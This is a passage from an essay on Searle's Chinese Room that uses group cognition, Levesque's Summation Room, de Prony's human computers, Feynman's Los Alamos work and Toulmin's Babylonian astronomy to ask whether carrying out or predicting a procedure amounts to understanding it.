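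Without the operator, the book, the baskets of characters and the pile of paper do nothing. A defender of the program will reply that a computer with the power off does nothing either, and that the system is the book *in use*, no matter who uses it. The philosopher David Chalmers takes roughly this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he regards the operator as a mere "causal facilitator" whose own conscious states have no bearing on those of the system. If so, her actions help run the system, but whether she understands Chinese doesn't affect whether the system does.

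The virtual mind reply offers another way to identify the system, as a further mind created by carrying out the computation. The conclusions about the three operators are then very different.

| Operator | System including the operator | Book and paper alone | Further mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improviser | Understands, if a whole takes on the understanding that does its work | Do not understand; nobody opens the book | None, because nobody runs the program |
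| Obedient operator | As open as with Searle, unless she owns the system | Do nothing until someone uses them | As open as with Searle |
| Translator | Understands, through his English and the manual | Do not understand; the manual has no replies in it | No reason to suppose one, because the replies are his own |

The line is hard to draw in existing systems too. Chen and colleagues note that many AI products that look like a single model actually pass queries among several models and tools. Where researchers can't see how the parts fit together, they may have to ask about understanding at whatever level they can examine.

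### A fluent operator with the program in her head

Internalisation appears to make the choice unnecessary. Once a native Chinese speaker has memorised the program and the data, no part of the system is outside her. If she and the system are the same thing, the system understands Chinese because she does.

Searle could accept this without changing his position. He denies only that anyone understands *by virtue of* running a program, and the operator knew Chinese before she learned the program. Similarly, humming while he fills in a tax return isn't what makes an accountant understand tax law.

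Cole and Block would deny that the operator is the system, since they compare such a case to two persons sharing one head. If the operator is fluent, both persons know Chinese, so we can no longer tell them apart by language, though we might by what they say about themselves. Suppose someone asks her in Chinese what she had for breakfast. She had toast, but the program yields the answer "rice porridge", and she writes it down. She understands the sentence and knows that it is false of her. She isn't lying, because she isn't using it to tell anyone what she ate. If the answer expresses a belief at all, the belief is someone else's. Chalmers describes the original room similarly, as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space".

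An actor also says false things about breakfast and understands them, and no second person in the actor's head believes them. The comparison isn't perfect, because a playwright chose the actor's words, while the program could produce the answer about porridge without anyone having thought of it first. Still, the false answer shows only that the operator isn't its author, not that somebody else in her head is. If there is somebody else, her knowledge of Chinese is no evidence of whether they understand it, just as Searle's ignorance of Chinese was no evidence.

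Levesque denies that there are any Type 1 books for Chinese, so on his view any operator who memorised an adequate book would end up knowing the language. Her understanding would come from the same procedure that produces her answers, so it would not be idle. The obedient operator's knowledge is idle only because she acquired it elsewhere and doesn't use it.

### The navigation team

We can check these invented cases against real groups of people at work. In 1980 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched a navigation team on the bridge of a US Navy ship. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats such a team and its instruments as a single computing system, and argues that a group can have cognitive properties that no one could predict from the properties of its members.

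Hutchins, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, explains how the navigators worked out the ship's position on paper charts. They measured the bearing from the ship to at least three landmarks. Each bearing gave a line on the chart that the ship had to be on. Two crossing lines fix a position, and the third checks it. The three lines normally form a triangle. A small triangle means the measurements agree, while a large one means something has gone wrong. Hutchins remarks that a navigator's anxiety is generally proportional to the size of the triangle.

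Suppose the sailor who takes one of the bearings is experienced, knows the harbour and could plot the position himself. His job is to find a landmark, sight it and report a number. A novice who read the scale equally well would report the same number, and the team would draw the same triangle. The experienced sailor understands the whole procedure, but at that post his understanding has no more effect on the result than the obedient operator's does.

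Understanding affects the work done at the chart. The lines have to cross at steep angles for the triangle they form to be useful, so the navigators must foresee where the ship will be at the next fix and choose landmarks to suit. Hutchins's video recordings show them trying out lines before drawing any, by running a finger over the chart or through the air above it. Someone who could draw the lines but didn't see why the angles mattered would choose worse landmarks, and the team would know its position less accurately. Two members of a team can therefore understand the same thing while only one member's understanding contributes to what the team does.

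In UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, a note on the last chapter of his book, Hutchins describes his key claim that mainstream cognitive science made a serious mistake when it assumed that socio-cultural systems have the same cognitive properties as the people who take part in them. Applying this to Searle's room, he concludes that the room as a whole knows Chinese although Searle doesn't. But if it is a mistake to assume that a system and its members have the same cognitive properties, we also can't infer that a team knows something because one of its members does.

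Hutchins has evidence that a group and its members can diverge in both directions. After a sudden equipment failure, one team had to calculate its position with charts and pocket calculators. He reports that the organisation found a workable way to divide the task before any of its members had seen the solution. He also simulated communities of artificial neural networks and found that more communication between them was not always better. He notes that a group does not always do better than an individual.

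His observations show how people and instruments can compute something together. They are weaker evidence that a system can understand what nobody in it understands, because someone on a ship's bridge can read the chart, unlike in Searle's room, where nobody understands the symbols.

### What a group understands when its members do

Philosophers have only recently asked whether groups understand things, as opposed to believing or knowing them. Kenneth Boyd's *Group Understanding* (2019) considers two accounts. On a deflationary account, a group understands something if and only if most or all of its members do. On an inflationary account, the group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. Boyd argues that both accounts have problems.

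Suppose the group is the people in the room. On the deflationary account, the group understands Chinese if the operator does, because she is its only member. This holds whether or not she uses the rulebook, and even the system that talks about the Yankees qualifies. But it depends on there being only one operator. If one student in Dneprov's stadium happened to know Portuguese, the stadium would still not understand Portuguese on the deflationary account, because she is nowhere near a majority. The inflationary account doesn't allow an inference from one member's understanding to the group's either, since it requires something more for the group to understand.

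A familiar difficulty for deflationary accounts is how to add up the members. Suppose that explaining why a bridge fell down takes three steps, and that each of three engineers grasps two of them:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

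The group of engineers understands the explanation if understanding each step is enough, but nobody understands it if that requires understanding the whole. Which standard is right probably depends on whether the engineers talk to each other, which the deflationary account leaves out.

Supporters of inflationary accounts usually rely on "divergence arguments", which aim to show that a group can have a property, such as a justified belief, that none of its members has. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of a murder trial in which the jurors have different evidence and the jury justifiedly believes something that no juror justifiedly believes.

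Conversely, a jury can fail to understand something that every juror understands. Suppose all twelve jurors have read in the newspaper exactly how a thief got into a building, and the judge orders them to disregard it. If they obey, they will reach the same verdict on the evidence in court as twelve people who hadn't read the story. Each juror understands how the thief got in, but it would be odd to credit the jury with that understanding, since the judge's order was meant to exclude it. The jurors are in the same position as the obedient operator, and even though all of them understand, that doesn't seem to be enough for the jury to understand.

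Sven Delarivière suggests a reason in *Collective Understanding*. He argues that we attribute understanding to groups, as we do to individuals, mainly on the basis of their abilities. Members' knowledge affects a group's abilities only if the group can draw on it. A jury that obeys the judge can't draw on it, and neither can a room whose operator keeps to the rulebook. Delarivière's approach leaves open whether the rulebook gives the room the ability anyway.

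One can also doubt that there is any group-level subject. Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that when people credit a group with solving a problem, they need to assume only that several agents brought about the result. They need not assume a group agent over and above the members, even if no member could have solved the problem alone. On this view, "the room understood the question" is true in the improviser's case only as a way of reporting that she understood it. The argument also suggests that the obedient operator's answers are the joint work of the operator and whoever wrote the rulebook. This removes one reason for thinking that a system understands, namely that it accomplishes more than anyone in it could, but it doesn't show that a system can't understand.

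### Minds with minds inside them

On a stricter principle, nothing that has a mind can have parts with minds of their own. If this is true, any system with a person as a part has no mind, so it can't understand the computation even if the person does.

Hilary Putnam introduced a principle of this kind in a 1967 paper now known as *The Nature of Mental States*. His functionalist account allowed any organism with the right sort of internal organisation to feel pain, provided it does not divide into parts that each have that sort of organisation. He added this condition to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain.

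As worded, Putnam's clause may not apply to the room. A swarm divides into bees that might all feel pain, but the room divides into one woman and paper, and the paper lacks the relevant kind of organisation. The clause would exclude the room only if it were read as forbidding even one part with a mind. That reading seems too strong, because a woman in late pregnancy can feel pain even though the child she is carrying may be able to feel it too. Like Hayes's proposal, it would also imply that an electronic computer could understand Chinese but the room could not, even if both ran the same program.

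Block objected to Putnam's clause in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He imagines a region of the universe where tiny intelligent beings build ships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A traveller settles there and eats the local food, and over the years the ships replace the ordinary matter in his body. His brain still works the same way, and he talks and acts as before. By Putnam's clause, he may no longer have a mind, because his parts now contain beings with minds. Block sees no reason to believe that he has lost it.

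Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, includes a similar restriction and gives a reason for it. The theory assigns each physical system a quantity, Φ (phi), that measures how far the system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. According to the theory's *exclusion postulate*, when several candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Two people in conversation therefore don't form a third conscious being, because each brain is far more integrated than the pair. Similarly, the rulebook adds little integration to what the operator's brain already has, so on this theory she is conscious and the room isn't.

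On this theory, the room's lack of consciousness doesn't depend on whether the operator knows Chinese. The postulate is also only about consciousness, so someone who thinks a system can understand without being conscious can accept it and still hold that the room understands.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that the postulate would make consciousness nearly irrelevant to what people do. Suppose the members of a society exchange more and more information, until the Φ of the whole rises just above that of any one member. At that moment they would all stop being conscious, though each would go on talking and acting as before. Similarly, if engineers connected a fluent operator closely enough to her equipment, one more slight connection could end her experience of reading Chinese without changing a single character of her answers.

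## Does being able to carry out a procedure amount to understanding it?

Searle says that he could memorise the whole Chinese program and still know no Chinese. Levesque calls a book that someone could memorise without gaining understanding Type 1, and denies that there could be one for Chinese. Since nobody has seen a rulebook good enough to settle the matter, Levesque considers a much simpler task, adding up numbers.

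### The Summation Room

A person who can't add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers on it, and he has to pass back their sum.

Book A is a lookup table for the sums of twenty ten-digit numbers. It has ten billion chapters, one for every ten-digit number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, each section has ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person goes to the chapter for the first number on his sheet, then to the section for the second, and continues until he has used all twenty. There he finds the correct sum, a number of at most twelve digits, and copies it out. He hasn't added anything, any more than if he had phoned a friend for the answer. If he somehow memorised Book A, he would look like someone adding in his head, but he would still only be looking up answers.

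This is Searle's argument with sums in place of Chinese. But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰ (the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰), so each atom would have to hold at least 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A shorter book listing 10²⁰ sums, about the most that anyone could store in 2009, wouldn't help, because the chance of finding a random sheet of numbers in it would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

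Book B is short enough to memorise. It contains a ten-by-ten table and four procedures:

- PROC1 takes two digits. The person finds the row for one and the column for the other, and reads off the two-digit entry where they meet.
- PROC2 takes a digit N and a three-digit number ABC. He applies PROC1 to N and C and calls the result PQ. He applies it to P and B and calls the result RS, then to A and R and calls the result UV. The answer is VSQ.
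- PROC3 takes a three-digit number and a column of twenty digits. He applies PROC2 to the number and the first digit, then to the result and the second digit, and so on down the column.
- PROC4 takes the whole sheet. He applies PROC3 to each column from right to left, writes down the last digit of each result, and carries the other two digits into the next column. At the leftmost column he writes down all three.

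When the person applies PROC2 to 7 and 058, he first looks up 7 and 8 in the table and finds 15, so P is 1 and Q is 5. The entry for 1 and 5 is 06, so R is 0 and S is 6. The entry for 0 and 0 is 00, so V is 0. The answer, VSQ, is 065, which is the correct sum of 58 and 7. If a whole column came to 065, he would write down 5 and start the next column from 006. A full sheet has ten columns of twenty digits, with three lookups for each digit, so he needs 600 lookups in a table with 100 entries.

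Levesque claims that whoever learns Book B has learned to add. This claim is hard to deny, because most of us learned much the same method at school.

Levesque also counts the procedure in Book C as adding, even though its table is enormous. A device stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10²⁰ sums in all. The person uses it to add the numbers on his sheet to a running total one at a time, and keeps track of the carries on scrap paper. Levesque's reason is that this is ordinary column addition with each ten-digit number treated as a single digit. But if the sheet only ever had two numbers on it, the person would get the answer by using the device once, and Levesque would no longer say that the person could add, even if he had memorized all 10²⁰ sums.

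On this view, the test is whether the procedure extends to new cases. With perhaps one more page, Book B would cover lists of any length and numbers of any size. Adding another ten-digit number to the sheet requires 30 more lookups from the person with Book B, but it would make Book A ten billion times as long.

### Adding without knowing it

The person who has learned Book B may not realise that he is adding. He may never have heard of addition, and the book could use unfamiliar signs instead of digits. Levesque compares him to Bob, who speaks French, which is Alice's first language. Bob can therefore speak Alice's first language, but he may not know that he can.

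The comparison understates the gap. Bob lacks one fact about Alice, and as soon as he hears it he can go and talk to her. Suppose someone tells the man with the disguised Book B that he has been adding. If he already knows about numbers, he still has to find out which sign stands for which number. If he doesn't, the news is no use to him. He can't use his signs to count the people in a queue, or say which of two signs stands for the larger number. If he makes a slip and gets a total smaller than one of the numbers on the sheet, he won't notice anything odd, though anyone who knew what a sum was would.

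The steps in Book B don't even establish that it is about addition. Powers of ten are multiplied by adding their exponents, so 10⁷ × 10⁵⁸ = 10⁶⁵. People outside who read "7" as 10⁷ and "058" as 10⁵⁸ could therefore use the man to multiply, and he would do exactly what he did before. Levesque could reply that the man knows how to do both. That seems fair, but then he has learned a pattern that the two tasks share, and he can't have learned from the book which of them he is doing.

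The person's understanding of numbers can also vary while his answers stay the same. In a footnote, Levesque replaces the table in PROC1 with two identical rulers, marked at equal intervals from 00 to 19. To combine 7 and 8, the person puts the start of one ruler against the 7 on the other, finds the 8 on the first ruler, and reads the 15 beside it on the other. He can see that 15 lies further along than 8 and that combining a number with 0 doesn't move it, which a person using the table doesn't see. The rulers give him at least the beginning of an idea of size.

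Nor does being able to carry out a procedure bring any grasp of why it works. Levesque mentions a method of multiplication that Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962, which is far from what children learn at school but is still clearly multiplication. For 23 × 14 it goes like this:

1. Multiply the first digits: 2 × 1 = 2.
2. Multiply the last digits: 3 × 4 = 12.
3. Add the digits of each number and multiply the totals: 5 × 5 = 25.
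4. Subtract the first two results from the third: 25 − 2 − 12 = 11.
5. Take 2 hundreds, 11 tens and 12 ones, which make 322.

This method needs three small multiplications here, where the school method needs four. When it is applied repeatedly to the halves of longer numbers, the work of multiplying two n-digit numbers grows roughly as n^1.58 instead of n². Anyone who can follow the list can multiply with it, and could do so for years without noticing why it works. It works because the 25 in step 3, which is (2 + 3) × (1 + 4), equals the products from steps 1 and 2 plus 2 × 4 and 3 × 1, and those last two add up to the number of tens.

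### From sums to Chinese

Levesque returns to the Chinese room and argues that there is no way to fake the sums of twenty ten-digit numbers. An unrestricted conversation in Chinese is far more complicated, so it must be at least as hard to fake. Searle asks us to imagine a Type 1 book for Chinese, so he needs to give a reason to think this would be easier than a Type 1 book for the sums, which only has to give a twelve-digit answer to a 200-digit message.

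The argument about lookup tables is convincing. Block pointed out that a conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so a large enough table could hold a sensible reply for each. The Summation Room illustrates how large that is, since a table for even a single page of digits would be too large. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point without limiting length. A Chinese speaker can ask the room to multiply any two numbers, and no finite list could hold all the products, so a finite rulebook has to contain a method of multiplication. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) adds that a table of replies grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so no human being could search it fast enough to pass for a Chinese speaker.

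But the man in Searle's room follows rules, as Schank's programs did, rather than looking up answers in a list. Even if he memorised rules for Chinese as compact and general as Book B's rules for sums, Searle would still say that the man did not know which word meant "hamburger".

The argument also overlooks a difference between sums and Chinese. Levesque defines addition as taking numbers apart, working on the pieces and putting the results together, and he counts any procedure that does this for arbitrary lists. Given that definition, it is unsurprising that nobody can produce all the right sums without adding. To get the same result for Chinese, one would have to define understanding Chinese as having any general procedure that produces good Chinese replies, and Searle rejects that definition.

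A person can know how to carry out even a complex procedure without knowing what it is being used for. Websites commonly store passwords in scrambled form using a hash function, a fixed set of rules that turns a message of any length into a short string of characters. There are far too many possible messages for a lookup table, so anyone who got the right strings by hand would have to be computing the function. He would know how to compute it, but he might not know that the messages were passwords.

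A defender of Levesque can say that a conversation is different, because good replies depend on what the messages mean. To answer whether the man in the story ate his hamburger, a rulebook must somehow keep track of what he ordered, what arrived and what he did next. That is a decent reason to expect the rules to contain something like a model of restaurants, but an operator who memorises them may still not recognise it as one, just as the man with the disguised Book B doesn't recognise numbers. At most, the operator would know how to converse in Chinese without knowing that he was conversing, which is much less than a native speaker knows.

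### Arithmetic in letters

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle thinks that a good way to test a theory of mind is to imagine doing what the theory says will create understanding. The psychologist Christian Kaernbach had people actually do this in an experiment published in 2005. Participants learned the rules of a finite field, a set with a limited number of members that one can add and multiply much like ordinary numbers. Kaernbach wrote the members as letters.

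For illustration, take the remainders that whole numbers leave when divided by 5, and write K, M, P, R and T for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Since 3 + 4 is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2, R and T give P. The full table for addition is:

| | K | M | P | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K** | K | M | P | R | T |
| **M** | M | P | R | T | K |
| **P** | P | R | T | K | M |
| **R** | R | T | K | M | P |
| **T** | T | K | M | P | R |

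Someone can memorize the 25 entries without knowing what the letters stand for, but someone who knows can work them out.

Kaernbach's participants first worked from a table of rules and later internalised them, as Searle does when he leaves the room. As Searle would have predicted, they mastered the rules but didn't report any knowledge of what the letters meant.

Kaernbach also tested the virtual mind reply by looking for signs that following the rules had produced an understanding of the letters that the participants couldn't report. Such an understanding might show in their reaction times, so he compared these with the reaction times of a control group who knew what the task was about. The two patterns were very similar, but Kaernbach attributed the similarity to memory load (some problems require people to hold more in mind) and response priming (an earlier response can make a later one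 quicker). Both would affect people whether or not they knew what the letters meant. He found no trace of tacit knowledge in the uninformed group.

This is fairly good evidence that people can master a set of rules without learning what the rules are about, even unconsciously. It is weak evidence against virtual minds. Cole's further mind is supposed to come from a program that can talk about its height and its breakfast, and nobody expects a table of letters to produce one. Even if it did, it isn't clear why that mind should affect the participant's reaction times, since the mind would depend on which steps he carried out, not on how long he took. Also, if the control group had come to answer from memory too, their knowledge of the arithmetic may not have affected their own reaction times, and the absence of such an effect in the other group would then mean little.

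Levesque could accept the result as well. The field is small enough for people to memorise its table, and he agrees that someone who memorises all the answers need not know how to add. A test of his claim would need a task too large to memorise.

### Logarithms made like pins

The people who once worked as computers had far larger tasks. After the French Revolution, the new metric system divided the right angle into decimal parts, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. The government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony to produce new ones on a scale that would impress the world. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an 1824 lecture, de Prony recalls that he could not have hoped to live long enough to finish using the usual methods. Then he found Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, opened it at the passage on pin factories,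 and decided "to manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

He divided the work among three groups. Four or five distinguished mathematicians dealt with the formulas and calculated some basic numbers. Seven or eight experienced calculators used these to fill in the top line of each page. Seventy or eighty other people filled in the remaining 99 lines using only addition and subtraction, which was all the arithmetic they needed to know.

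Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed machines to take over this third group's work, explained how the method works with a table of squares:

| Number | Square | Gap to the next square | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

The last column never changes, so a worker who starts with only the 1, 3 and 2 in the top line can add 3 to 1 to get the next square, add 2 to 3 to get the next gap, and continue indefinitely. Logarithms and sines need more columns, and their last column is only nearly constant, so the workers needed new starting numbers at the top of every page.

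Each of them did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. According to de Prony, nearly all of them had no theoretical notion of what they were doing. In under two years they and their colleagues produced about 2.3 million numbers, 99 percent of them by this method.

Unlike the man with the disguised Book B, these workers knew they were adding, but they didn't know how to find a logarithm. A worker asked for the logarithm of a number would have had nothing to start from, and the same additions with different starting numbers would have given him squares. The workers are a very clear example of people who carry out a computation without understanding it. Unlike in Searle's room, however, there were mathematicians down the corridor who did understand it.

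De Prony noticed that the pages with the fewest mistakes came from the workers of "the most limited intelligence". Babbage retold this as a point about knowledge, saying that nine-tenths of the group knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and that they were usually more accurate than those who knew more. These are different claims, and neither man gave figures for the errors. De Prony's lecture also looks back about thirty years. Many of the workers had taken the job as a refuge from the politics of the time, and people who fear arrest might add badly whatever their education. Still, the observation isn't implausible. Turing's knowledge of chess led him to depart from his own chess program on the first move, and a worker who knows only how to add would not be tempted to depart from the procedure in this way.

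### What the operators at Los Alamos knew

The physicist Richard Feynman tells a story with the opposite moral in *Los Alamos From Below*. During the Second World War, he took over a group that did calculations on IBM punch-card machines at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The Army had chosen the operators for their engineering ability but told them nothing, so the numbers they punched into cards meant nothing to them. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to give them a lecture on what they were doing, they invented better methods, worked at night without supervision, and finished nine problems in three months.

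The laboratory's own history largely supports the numbers. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, reports that the group went from fewer than one problem a month to 12 between April and July 1945, and thinks the lecture probably took place that April. But Archer attributes much of the gain to running up to three problems at once, with cards of a different colour for each, which used machines that would have stood idle during a single problem.

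If the operators thought of this, as Archer suggests, the lecture may have helped them to. But a history of the project from OSTI, the technical information office of the US Department of Energy, credits Feynman. The group also had a new head. The previous one, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in what the machines could do that, according to Feynman, he had stopped supervising anyone. And people who learn that they are helping to win a war have a reason to work harder, whether or not they understand the calculations any better.

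The way the operators dealt with mistakes reveals more about what they understood. A calculation was a deck of about fifty cards that went through the machines repeatedly. If a card had a wrong number on it, the error spread to a few neighbouring cards in the next cycle and a few more in the one after. At first the group went back and redid the work. Later the operators saw that they could take about ten cards from around the error and run them separately. The small deck went round faster, so it could catch up with the big one and replace the damaged part. To think of this, they had to understand how the procedure worked, including how the results of one step enter into the next, and not just know each step. They could have understood this without knowing that the numbers were about a bomb.

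Others at the laboratory did their work with very little understanding of either kind. Before the IBM machines arrived, Feynman and his colleagues tested the program with a room of women using desk calculators. Each woman did a single operation; one only cubed the number on a card and passed it on. They worked as fast as the machines were expected to, until they got tired. In an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, someone who did calculations for the theorist Robert Serber remembers knowing that the project might end the war quickly and involved a tremendous amount of mathematics, and not asking questions.

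Feynman again argued for explanations at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that separated uranium for the bomb. The staff didn't know how the bomb worked. The Army thought the plant would never hold enough purified uranium to be dangerous, but a small fraction of that amount can be deadly when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons are much more effective at causing fission. The officers wanted Feynman just to tell the staff what to do. He answered that they couldn't "obey a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works".

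Taken literally, this is false, as the women with their desk calculators had shown. But safety rules for a chemical plant, unlike the rules those women followed, don't cover everything that could happen. On an earlier visit, the physicist Emilio Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but missed those in the room on the other side of the wall. Someone following a rule about how many boxes a room may hold would have missed them too, whereas someone who knows that neutrons can pass through a wall has a reason to look. After hearing how neutrons behave, the staff at Oak Ridge set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

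A few months later the engineers took Feynman through the blueprints. He didn't know what the symbols meant, and it was too late to ask. He pointed to a small square with a cross in it and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, expecting to hear that it was a window. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he was right, and his escort called him a genius. One good remark proves very little, which is also why Levesque insists on conversations that are unrestricted and as long as necessary.

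### Competence without comprehension

The table-makers had what the philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Searle's most persistent critics, calls "competence without comprehension". Termites have it too, since they build elaborate mounds without any idea of what a mound is. Dennett traces the idea to Darwin and Turing. In 1868 a critic of Darwin complained that the theory of evolution implied one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the theory does imply this, and that it is true. He says Turing found the same thing in arithmetic, since a perfect computing machine doesn't have to know what arithmetic is.

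Searle could agree with all of that, but he and Dennett disagree about what comprehension is. Dennett holds that it consists of further competences and comes in degrees, so there is nothing beyond competences for the man in the room to lack.

This fits the Summation Room well. The man with Book B has one of the abilities that make up an understanding of addition, but he lacks others, such as counting, comparing, estimating, and spotting a total that can't be right. With the rulers he comes a little closer to understanding it. If he acquired all of these abilities, and could also explain why we carry digits and work out his change in a shop, it would be strange to insist that he still didn't understand addition.

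It is harder to blame missing abilities for the failure of Searle's man to understand Chinese. He can already answer any question that a native speaker can, so he has more of the relevant abilities than the man with Book B has in arithmetic. Dennett can point out that Searle's man still lacks many others, such as translating a sentence into English or acting on a warning in Chinese. The two philosophers disagree about whether someone could have all of these abilities and still understand nothing, and examples of people who have only a few of them won't settle that.

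### Checking a proof

Mathematicians also encounter the gap between carrying out a procedure and understanding it. A fully formal proof is a list of lines, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking it is an effective method, so it requires no insight, and a computer can do it.

In Babbage's table, the gaps between the squares are the odd numbers, so the first two odd numbers add up to 4, the first three to 9, and in general the first *n* to *n*². The proof starts with the first odd number, 1, which is 1². If the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*², then adding the next odd number, 2*k* + 1, gives *k*² + 2*k* + 1 = (*k* + 1)². The claim therefore holds for 1, and whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next, so it holds for all of them.

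A reader can check every line of the proof and be certain of the result, and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. A picture helps. A square of dots with *k* dots on each side becomes the next larger square when you add a row of *k* dots along the bottom, a column of *k* down the side, and one dot in the corner. This adds 2*k* + 1 dots, which is always an odd number. Many people would say they understand the theorem only once they have seen the picture, even though it doesn't make the theorem any more certain.

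If the goal of mathematics is understanding, solving a problem is only a proxy for it. It was a good proxy when people did all the work, because a person who found a hard proof had usually come to understand a great deal. People can still gain understanding by studying a machine's proof, but that takes more work, and checking the proof line by line isn't enough.

A person can also understand a result without calculating it. At Los Alamos, Feynman once did a calculation so elaborate that he couldn't explain the result, although he was usually good at that. When he began to describe it to Enrico Fermi, Fermi asked him to wait, thought for a moment, and correctly explained how it would come out and why, without having done the calculation.

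## Is predicting an output the same as grasping what it means?

Fermi could tell how Feynman's calculation would come out without doing it. An operator in the Chinese room might learn to do something similar by habit. After ten years of copying characters, he might usually know which one the rulebook requires next, but he still couldn't say what any of the conversations was about.

Learning to predict the output is less far-fetched than memorising the whole program. In stories about hamburgers, the character 包 often comes after 汉堡. A reader who knows no Chinese can now make that prediction, and someone who had learned many thousands of such patterns could predict fairly well. Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, though from vastly more text. People can use symbols skilfully without understanding them. In 2015 Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who didn't speak French, won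 the French-language Scrabble world championship after memorising the permitted words.

The operator can predict the symbols, but predicting how the procedure will behave is a different skill. For example, he might know that a question ending in 吗 sends him to a short chapter near the front of the rulebook, or that a long story will keep him busy all afternoon. A messenger who carried the slips back and forth could learn to guess characters without knowing any of this, because he has never seen the rulebook. The programmer who wrote the rulebook may know all of it and still be bad at guessing characters.

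Neither skill amounts to knowing what the symbols mean. A Chinese speaker who reads that a man stormed out of a restaurant expects him to be hungry still. The operator expects the character 饿, which means "hungry", to appear in the answer. The two may be right on exactly the same occasions, even though only the Chinese speaker's prediction is about the man.

### Eighty-three per cent and seventy-six per cent

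Chen and colleagues describe two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of measured distances. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, whereas the measurements include its effects. Two imaginary scientists agree on these results but not on what they mean. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance is at least part of what understanding is, so LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and that EQUATION understands them better because of what is inside it.

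The difference matters when Dr Decode learns that a high score came from a table. If the score is only a sign of understanding, Dr Decode can disregard it, but if understanding consists in getting a high score, the score's source is irrelevant.

Dr Benchmark doesn't have to favour LOOK-UP, though. Suppose the test had 100 questions and we add ten about times that aren't in the table. LOOK-UP will get none of them right and stay at 83. EQUATION, if it keeps up its rate, will get seven or eight right and draw level, and any further questions of this kind will put it ahead. Chen and colleagues note that an ability-based account can favour EQUATION by counting performance on new cases. This gives us the *prediction criterion*, the proposal that understanding something means being able to predict its behaviour on new inputs.

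On a model-based account, EQUATION has the advantage over LOOK-UP even where the two give identical answers. It represents how distance depends on time (doubling the time quadruples the distance). A reader could work this out from LOOK-UP's entries, but nothing in the table connects one entry with another. EQUATION does less well on an account based on causal history. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection with real objects falling through air, though Chen and colleagues think this would support at most a narrow understanding, not an understanding of gravity.

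None of this helps an operator who carries out EQUATION by hand. Given the number 3, he squares it, multiplies by 9.8, halves the result and writes down 44.1. He can do this for times nobody has measured, and he doesn't know anything is falling. The criterion may well distinguish good systems from bad ones, but if working through the formula counts as predicting, he meets it as easily as a physicist.

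### Babylonian eclipses and a falling barometer

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the British philosopher of science Stephen Toulmin used Babylonian astronomy to distinguish prediction from understanding. From about 500 BCE, Babylonian astronomers learned to calculate the movements of the Moon and planets with surprising reliability, using arithmetic and no geometrical model of the heavens. They often raised a quantity by a fixed amount each month until it reached a maximum, then lowered it by the same amount until it reached a minimum. One surviving tablet shows a seventeen-step calculation of the dates of the new moons for 104 to 101 BCE. Toulmin concluded that the Babylonians were excellent forecasters who lacked understanding. He contrasted them with the early Greek philosophers of Ionia, who had many ideas about what the heavenly bodies were but could forecast very little.

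The historian of science Francesca Rochberg gives some support to this verdict and a reason to distrust it. Rochberg (2018) finds it difficult to argue that the Babylonians had models in the modern sense, since it isn't clear that their predictive schemes refer to anything in the heavens beyond the phenomena. But Rochberg (2024), in *Astronomy, Ṭupšarrūtu, and Knowledge in the Cuneiform World*, criticises historians who judge other cultures' science by the standard of Greek science. If understanding the Moon means having a physical or geometrical picture of it, the Babylonians did not understand it, by definition. It is safer to say that the Babylonians could not have learned from the arithmetic alone why it worked for eclipses but would not have worked for earthquakes.

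Toulmin was arguing against a view that was then nearly orthodox. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions at the time. When a mercury thermometer is put quickly into hot water, for example, the mercury drops before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. Anyone who knew these laws and conditions in advance could have predicted the drop by the same argument. For Hempel and Oppenheim, explanation and prediction therefore have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event has happened. Philosophers call this the *symmetry thesis*.

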